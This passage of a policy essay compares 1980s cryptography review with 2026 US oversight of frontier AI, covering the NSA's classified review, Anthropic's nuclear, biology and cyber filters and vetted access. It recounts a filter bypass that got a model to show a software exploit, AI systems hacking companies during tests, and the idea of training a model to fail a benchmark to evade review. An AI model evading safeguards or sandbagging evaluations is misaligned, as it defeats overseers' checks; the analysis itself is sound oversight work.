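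Foreign supply and industry pressure therefore seem to have been the main reasons the product rules changed, while the lawsuits did more to secure the exemption for public source code. These causes overlapped, since the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest all joined the same brief in Bernstein's appeal.

### Gains and losses

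Businesses gained a larger market and the stronger protection they needed. A 1995 government counterintelligence report, which the National Academies quote, said that foreign intelligence collectors were intercepting faxes through state-owned telephone companies, and that faxes made up about half of all overseas telecommunications. Private citizens also gained a way to keep their messages and credit card numbers from eavesdroppers.

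Officials warned of serious losses. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that encryption could hide the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies. The NSA's deputy director said in Karn's case that intercepting foreign communications was essential to national defence. The National Research Council's committee agreed that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations and prosecutions. These were mostly predictions, and none came with a public count of lost cases or intelligence. Such a count would be difficult to make, since an agency often can't tell what was in a message it failed to read.

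The controls gave the government several years of delay, which may have been very useful to the NSA. They also left Americans with fewer strong encryption products to choose from and hindered researchers. The National Research Council found that the voluntary review of papers had done no lasting harm to academic work, whereas the Ninth Circuit's majority concluded that the export rules had discouraged Bernstein and other scientists from valuable scientific expression. Keeping a legal fallback seems to have damaged research more than asking for cooperation had.

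### How researchers disclose broken ciphers now

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

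HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. The model found one, which reduced the expected number of steps to recover a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Trying every 40-bit key takes more steps than that, although the two kinds of step are not directly comparable. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal.

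Anthropic told HAWK's designers, including Leo Ducas, about the weakness in June. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also credited the model with helping to find it. Anthropic consulted academics and gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, then released the paper with working code and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The government saw the work before publication, as it had under the 1981 scheme, but so did the people who could repair or withdraw the design.

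This was a relatively easy case. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, and the competition existed to find such flaws. The researchers could also run the attack from start to finish to check that it worked. The same model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

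Anthropic raised but did not answer the harder question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher people already rely on. Publishing the break immediately could help criminals before anyone had installed a replacement. Warning the government privately would avoid that, but would also alert an intelligence agency that might prefer to use the flaw.

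## Deciding which AI models count as dangerous and who tests them

The US government tests AI models before release through two voluntary channels. A Commerce Department centre has had agreements with developers since 2024. A June 2026 executive order added a separate review, and the NSA director decides which models it covers.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

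Access after release is useful because developers keep changing the model and users find ways of prompting it that the testers missed. The 1981 scheme needed nothing similar because a paper stays the same after publication.

The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the centre looked for, what it found or whether a company changed anything as a result. The cryptography review at least produced public counts in its early years.

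Coverage improved in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and several other companies joined. NIST also announced a multi-agency task force, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that "many of the other leading labs" had joined, which suggests some had not. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no obvious reason to show their models to the US government.

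The institute thought these agreements could do most of what was needed. It endorsed a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share any model with materially new abilities with the centre a few weeks before public release. This would require no new law. The President's order a month later set up a similar arrangement but gave the main job to the NSA. The Commerce Department declined to tell Axios why the centre had no role.

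### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave three departments 60 days to set up the new review: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). They only had to consult the Commerce Department.

Clause (a) requires officials to develop and maintain a classified benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), presumes that officials have to maintain the benchmark because the most advanced models keep improving. Without updates, a threshold that only the best model reached in June might cover a dozen ordinary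 ones a year later. The benchmark measures only computer-attack skills, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others. The phrase follows the passage about setting the threshold, so it could refer to setting the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Cooley reads it as covering the decisions on each model. Under any of these readings, the other officials can advise the director but have no vote.

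Clause (b) lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. This partly solves the problem Hellman faced when the NSA would not tell him which topics to avoid, because a company can learn whether its model is over the threshold without learning where the threshold is. But each answer reveals something. If a company asks about three increasingly capable versions and is told "no", "no" and "yes", it knows that the threshold lies between the last two. Boak gave the same reason in his lectures for not saying whether the NSA could break DES.

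The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get the model before its public release, and "other" implies the government is one of them. Many accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) called this period "pre-public access", and the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) made a similar mistake.

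Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 30 days before the banks receive the model. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, access would begin on 2 March, after the banks had the model.

The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 offers one example. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and that Axios reported official approval for a broad launch on 8 July. That is 12 days, but the framework was still unfinished and later cases may differ.

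Developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or power company with early access can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers can use it. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that this could create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models early. Early access is easier to defend for an electricity utility than for a software company whose competitors have to wait.

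Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. The legal-affairs site Just Security argued that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create such a requirement anyway, and that the order cited no existing law that provided it.

The order only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority to impose licences. Defense One reported that it forbids agencies to impose them at all, but section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that declined a review and then faced action under another law could not sue on the basis of the order. This was a practical concern because the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the signing.

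### From 90 days to 30

An earlier outline of the order included a request for 90 days of access. According to Defense One, the administration dropped that version about two weeks before the signing, after the industry complained of overregulation. Tech Jack Solutions, a website that summarises other news reports, says developers, reportedly including OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted 14 days. It also repeats reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called the President before he withdrew the draft. The White House has not confirmed those reports.

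Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight. If the 14-day figure is right, the companies got most of what they wanted. They also had a reasonable argument for a short review, since a competitor that stays out of a voluntary scheme can release its model while theirs is still under review.

Thirty days should be plenty of time to run an automated benchmark, but it may be too short to check a surprising result. Two researchers took nearly a month to check Claude Mythos Preview's attack on weakened AES, so one such finding could take up the whole review. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the order also includes a review period too short to identify risks.

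### The framework finished in August

Clause (b) left the practical terms to a framework that officials were to design with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had met its deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of it.

The order classifies the benchmark, but the framework itself is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In that remark, the official explained why the administration felt free to withhold the document but identified no harm that publishing it would do.

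Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the meetings with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the main terms were:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
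- Open-weight models are outside it, and nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the terms may have changed since.

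It is unclear whose employees the access limits apply to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted the limits as applying to the developer's staff. Such limits would help with a problem, because companies use powerful models internally before releasing them. But the order requires protection against insiders when the government has access, so the limits may apply to federal employees instead.

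Because officials ask for nearly finished models, they test something close to what the public will use, but they see it only after any accident during its development. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA addressed part of this gap in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling AI systems that take significant unauthorised actions during training or testing. One of these practices is to notify the government.

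The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall copies of an open one, so checking open models before release is especially valuable. Nolan noted that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. A voluntary American review would probably have missed those anyway. In practice, the exclusion affects American developers of open models, who face fewer demands but worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

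The public does not know which companies are taking part, and DiMolfetta reported that the NSA did not name them. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. The companies may have agreed informally.

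The secrecy brought together people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then sent the group 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

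Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators asked in October how far the industry had influenced the framework. The framework was still secret a week later, when Conner raised another open question, whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There was no sign that the administration had published it by early December 2026.

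The senators had reason to ask, because the companies that commented on the draft are among those most likely to undergo the review. Authors' professional societies also helped design the 1981 scheme, but the study group published its proposal along with Davida's dissent, so cryptographers outside the group could judge the proposal.

### The 1981 scheme and the 2026 order

The table compares the study group's recommendations with the text of the White House order. The unpublished framework may add protections for developers that the order lacks.

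| | Cryptography review, 1981 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the subject | The NSA, after consulting technical societies | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials; the benchmark is classified |
| Who submits | Authors in the chosen fields who accept the NSA's invitation | Developers who choose to take part; reportedly closed models only |
| Deadline | A prompt reply while the journal considers the paper | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no deadline for a reply |
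| Duty to give reasons | "To the extent feasible" | None; officials share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | To a five-member committee, which gives advice | None |
| Published results | No fixed duty, but early counts of papers and objections became public | No duty, and no counts so far |
| Right to refuse | Authors and publishers may decline review or ignore advice | Developers may decline; the order creates no licensing power but no enforceable rights either |

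Mathematicians whose manuscripts raised concerns had a formal right of appeal, which AI companies now lack. Authors needed an appeal less than a developer might, because they could publish the next day with little to fear. The largest AI companies may not need a formal appeal if they can call the President, but a smaller developer without such contacts has nobody to turn to if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model.

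One of the NSA's complaints about the 1981 scheme was that an objection could come after a paper had already circulated. The order fixes this by letting the government see a covered model before banks and utilities do. The disadvantage is delay, which the 1981 scheme avoided by letting papers circulate while the NSA reviewed them.

### Should the NSA both set and apply the standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It argues that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

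If the benchmark has too few tasks, it could easily misclassify a model as dangerous by chance. Suppose it has 50 hacking tasks, and a model that completes at least 18 counts as dangerous. A model that can do 30% of such tasks will complete 15 on average, but it has about a 22% chance of reaching 18. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 72, which is the same percentage, the chance falls to about 4%. The NSA may well have thought of this, but its number of tasks and its threshold are secret, so outsiders can't check. Testers can also miss a dangerous model if they prompt it badly.

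The NSA might also be biased. It spies as well as defends, it wants access to all AI models, and a low threshold would give it more of them. The officials the director must consult could object, but they all belong to the same administration and most have security jobs. Ropes & Gray adds that a foreign developer might hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

There are still good reasons to let one agency do both jobs. Staff who discover a new method of attack can quickly add it to the test. The NSA had both jobs in the 1980s and objected to few papers, which shows that the dual role need not lead to widespread suppression.

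How much the concentration of power matters depends on the consequences of a designation. If a developer is free to refuse review, a mistaken designation does it little harm. The Center for American Progress thinks that refusing is already too risky and that the review amounts to a licence. If so, the NSA is both writing a rule and judging individual cases under it, with no appeal, and the case for involving another body is much stronger.

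### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are organisations outside the government that do long-term technical work for it. The Federation's examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.

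These centres have secure facilities and staff who know about AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from the developers, since their agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work. They could therefore examine the secret benchmark without revealing it, unlike the academics of 1980, who had no clearances. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources. However, the assessor could do much of the work before any model arrived, such as checking whether the benchmark has enough tasks.

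The centres' weak point is their dependence on the government. The federation sees their existing work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark as an advantage, but an organisation that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may be reluctant to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is bad. The centres seem better suited to catching technical errors than to resisting pressure. Letting them report disagreements to Congress as well as to the agency would help.

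Other proposals would use different assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a plan for private assessors, suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies. This is plausible while the number stays small, since a new private industry would take time to build and its firms would have so few customers that losing one would hurt their business. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside companies, on the model of bank and nuclear supervision. The examiners would apply a published scale of hazards that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

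Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies that signed a September accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but set no date for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor the company chooses and pays is a weaker check than one the government appoints, but it could have access for much longer than 30 days.

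Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put the job under civilian leadership, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Commerce Department's centre is the obvious candidate, but civilian status does not guarantee independence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A civilian agency would need legal protection from such pressure for its verdicts to be more trustworthy than the NSA's.

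### The case for a secret benchmark

Publishing a test of hacking ability could directly help attackers, because the most realistic tasks would use flaws that nobody has yet repaired. A public test would also soon stop measuring hacking ability accurately, since a developer could train its model on the tasks to make it look capable, or train it to fail them to avoid review. The NSA presumably bases its idea of a dangerous attack partly on its own methods, so publishing a detailed threshold might reveal what the agency can do.

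*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues instead that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. Taylor set up the Commerce Department's centre and now runs an AI company. He contrasts the summer's accidents, in which AI systems hacked outside companies during tests, with an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that anyone could check. The comparison is weaker for hacking tests, because repeating a successful attack, unlike checking a proof, might harm someone. But he is right that outsiders have little reason to trust a result when they cannot examine any part of the method.

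The NSA could keep its current test tasks secret and still describe the kinds of ability it tests for. It could also retire old tasks and publish them once the flaws are fixed, and report how many models it has reviewed and designated. The newspaper code of the Second World War was similarly specific without revealing secrets. Publishing an exact threshold is riskier because a company could aim for a score just below it.

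None of the arguments for keeping the benchmark secret applies to the rules on how long officials may keep a model, who may use it or how officials choose trusted partners. The National Research Council found in 1996 that people could debate cryptography policy without classified evidence, and the same is probably true of the August framework.

Developers may also need more detail than the public does. If the NSA tells a company only that its model has crossed the threshold, the company learns that the model may need stronger filters but not which requests to block.

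## Turning an official definition of danger into a filter

To stop its Claude models from helping people build nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to know which questions to block, and much of what makes a question dangerous is classified. In 2025 the company got help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Officials wrote a list of warning signs they could share, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

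### A list the company could read

NNSA staff began by testing the models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to break its safeguards to find weak points, since April 2024. They worked in a top-secret environment, where they could presumably ask questions too sensitive to type into a public website.

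After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of what the company calls nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose weapons designers need a measurement that hardly anyone else uses. Officials could tell the company to watch for questions about it without explaining what designers do with it. Even a list of such signs reveals some information, so officials may have left out the most revealing ones, which would make the filter weaker on those subjects.

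The NNSA had an easier task than the NSA had when Hellman asked it which subjects to avoid, because the NNSA was confiding in a few employees of one company rather than a whole academic field.

### What 300 test prompts can prove

Anthropic also had to check that the classifier worked. Real conversations would have made the best test, but Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used synthetic (invented) prompts. Anthropic generated test cases from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 of them. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

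The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, Anthropic reported, it labelled 96.2% correctly.

The missed prompts were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts in the test, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless.

A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is weak evidence that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a 44% chance of getting all 81 right. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but the test was too small to support that conclusion.

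### The classifier in live use

When Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the project on 21 August, the classifier was already monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic. It had mistakenly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the headlines.

A later step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors. The system reviews many flagged conversations together, which gives it more context than a single conversation does, and it recognised the misflagged ones as harmless talk about current events.

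The classifier also correctly flagged some prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying questions as part of their routine work and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a useful blind test, although someone with real harmful intent would probably try harder to look innocent. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it published no detection rate or false-positive rate for live use.

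The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. But a list of indicators will go out of date unless officials keep revising it, which requires them and the company to keep communicating. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department began reviewing its contracts with the company, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

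### Why most alarms are false

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but hardly any real conversations are. This makes a large difference to how far anyone can trust an alarm. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are hazardous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
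| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

The filter raises about 10,095 alarms, of which 95 (less than 1%) are correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless conversations. Testers would need to run more than 300,000 harmless prompts through a filter without a false positive to be reasonably confident that it was that good.

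A second check can help a lot. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes that the two checks do not tend to make the same mistakes, which is optimistic if both are AI systems from the same company.

The NSA's reviewers had a much easier job in the early 1980s, when they objected to two of about 46 papers. With the same error rates, the filter would have had only about a 4% chance of wrongly flagging any of the other 44.

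Having a person review every flagged conversation is also hard. At five minutes each, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read 10,095 of them. A false positive wastes staff time if the filter only alerts the company, but if the filter blocks the answer, the user is immediately denied it, and no person may ever review the mistake.

### Blocking answers or removing knowledge

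A developer could try to keep hazardous material out of a model's training data, or let the model learn it and block its use. Anthropic's latest filters for biology and computer attacks block use. In June 2026 it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for the public with strict filters, and as Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations with some of those filters lifted. The public version must therefore still have the hazardous abilities.

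If a developer blocks hazardous material while the model is in use, it can correct the filter in weeks and switch it off for people it trusts. Removing the material from the training data would deny it to everyone, including vaccine researchers, and the developer would have to choose what to remove before knowing what the model could do.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model might not work, either. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not specifically trained it for the task. A model can apparently acquire some biological skills from general scientific knowledge, which nobody would want to remove. The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models, because a developer cannot make people run its filter on their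 own computers.

### Biology filters

Officials wrote the list of indicators for nuclear weapons, but Anthropic drew the biology categories itself. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 it no longer thought this was enough, because the models had become more capable and it worried about well-resourced attackers. So it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. When the filter triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user got a notice of the switch.

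Anthropic said that over 95% of sessions involved no switch of this kind for any reason. Biologists had most of the trouble but make up a small share of users, so the overall figure can be high even if many of their sessions were switched. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch quickly brought a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions.

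The line is hard to draw because dangerous work and medical work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the toxic components of a snake venom. Similarly, making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. A question about either could come from a drug company or someone who intends harm.

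Over the summer the company rewrote the filter's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content. It consulted internal and external experts, generated new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the filter. In August it reported that biology questions now triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Patients could ask about their lab results and students about their coursework, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

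If the new filter still catches everything it should, then at least 85% of the earlier switches were for questions that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The company said it had verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the filter blocks 85% less because it has become more accurate or because it has become more lenient.

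The attempts at misuse seem to be real. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked "bad actors", including some whose research could have led to biological weapons. That is a reason to have some filter, but the report isn't enough to decide how wide the filter should be, because it doesn't include how many attempts got through or how many honest researchers the company turned away.

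### Cyber filters

Government officials influenced the filter for computer attacks more directly. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers found a way past the filter and got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and applied export controls to the model. By the end of June, Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

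The company said the technique had exposed nothing especially dangerous, because much weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. It had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the comparison. If the company was right, programmers lost some harmless help in order to stop Fable 5 from doing what weaker models would still do.

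Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It rates a bypass by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first criterion.

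The June filter had a deliberately wide "safety margin", so it blocked requests Anthropic thought were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic relaxed the filter in September, and *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filter. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the public model look for software flaws, though not write programs to exploit them. Three months earlier, the company had retrained the filter to stop a technique that mostly looked for flaws.

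The filters also lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a standard set of programming tasks. It scored 55.8%, while the same model with looser filters scored 60.9%. On a set of scientific research tasks in November, the two versions of the next model differed by only 0.7 points (74.6% against 75.3%), according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That difference is too small to mean much, given the usual noise in such tests.

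False-positive figures can understate how much a filter hinders researchers, because the company counts only blocked requests that the filter was not meant to block. If a virologist asks an honest question about a dangerous virus and the filter blocks it, the company doesn't count a false positive because the filter is meant to block that subject, even though she would consider it a mistake.

### Narrower categories and vetted access

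Anthropic reasonably replies that without a broad filter, it would have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. After release, it could narrow the filter's categories as it learned more, and professionals whose work was still blocked could apply for a less restricted version.

Claude now has two such programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams, which apply for the one that suits their work. The second programme, for the life sciences, loosens the filters that get in the way of professional research and keeps the others. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. By November both programmes were taking applications for the newest model, Mythos 5.2.

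OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is similar. It admits selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, after OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls. The company concedes that its standard filters can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Vetting makes sense because a person's purpose is often unclear from their question. A hospital laboratory worker and a terrorist might type the same sentence, but only the laboratory worker can show that they have a biosafety officer and an employer who will take responsibility for them.

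People with honest purposes but no institution behind them, such as independent security researchers or scientists at tiny companies, are the most likely to lose out. Foreign researchers faced a further barrier when Mythos 5.1 came out, because only US organisations could use it and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on when to admit others. As with the trusted partners in the June order, this gives officials a say in who gets the best tools as well as what counts as dangerous.

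Vetted access also does little to reduce false positives among people who haven't been vetted. If it removed half of the 10,000 false positives in the example, about 98% of the remaining alarms would still be false. Narrowing the categories helps more because it can benefit millions of people who will never apply for vetted access.

### Appealing against an automatic decision

In 1982, a cryptographer who disagreed with the NSA could ask it for reasons and then appeal to a five-member committee. A Claude user whose question triggers the filter learns that another model has answered it, but not which rule the question broke. The company has a good reason to be vague, because precise explanations would help an attacker, who unlike the cryptographer can try again a minute later, find wording that gets through.

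Most people would not find it worth appealing one blocked question. A student who wants to know how reactors work can rephrase the question or accept the weaker model's answer. Losing an account is more serious. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) treats automatic blocks separately from violations, but it allows the company to suspend or terminate a user's access if it only suspects a violation. At that point a person should review the case and tell the user at least what kind of conduct caused the suspicion.

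Complaints about the rule itself are the hardest to deal with. A pharmacologist might think the biology filter should not cover her branch of toxicology. Anthropic wrote that rule and can reconsider it, and in August it narrowed the rules after hearing from experts. A medical physicist's questions, meanwhile, might keep matching one of the nuclear indicators. If the classifier has misread the questions, Anthropic can fix it. But if the indicator is too broad, Anthropic's staff may not know the classified reason for it and cannot safely change it themselves. Only the NNSA can, and the physicist has no dealings with the NNSA and may not know it was involved.

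An agreement could fix this by requiring the company to collect such complaints and pass them to the agency, and by giving the agency a deadline to keep, narrow or drop the indicator. The physicist might never hear the reason, but someone who knew it would have looked at her case. Researchers could also complain through their professional societies, which would be more efficient than thousands of separate appeals.

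Outside checking need not take long. A reviewer could read a random 400 of the 10,095 alarms in the example in about 33 hours. They would expect to find around four real ones, which is enough to show that nearly all the alarms are false. Misses are harder to measure because the five hazardous conversations that the filter failed to flag are among almost 10 million others, and a sample of 400 would almost certainly contain none of them. To estimate the miss rate, somebody has to send test prompts without warning, as Anthropic's red-teamers did by accident.

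The government does test some filters. Researchers from the Commerce Department's centre tried both the old and the new cyber filters in June and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a filter also needs to let harmless work through. Officials are likely to be blamed for an attack that a filter missed but not for harmless programming that it blocked, so an agency that tests only for misses will tend to favour a wider filter. An independent assessor should report how often a filter makes each kind of error, and would need staff with security clearances to assess the nuclear list.

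Privacy limits how much outsiders can see. Anthropic normally requires conversations with its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Business customers disliked this, and the company is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This better protects customers' confidential data, but an assessor who wanted to count the filter's mistakes would have to ask each customer for permission.

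## Keeping a voluntary AI agreement voluntary

Anthropic rebuilt Fable 5's cyber filter in June 2026 because the government had forced the model off the market. Ten days after President Trump signed an order inviting developers to cooperate voluntarily, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. When OpenAI limited a release at the government's request two weeks later, it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

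### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they lived, including some of Anthropic's engineers.

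The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the restriction the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

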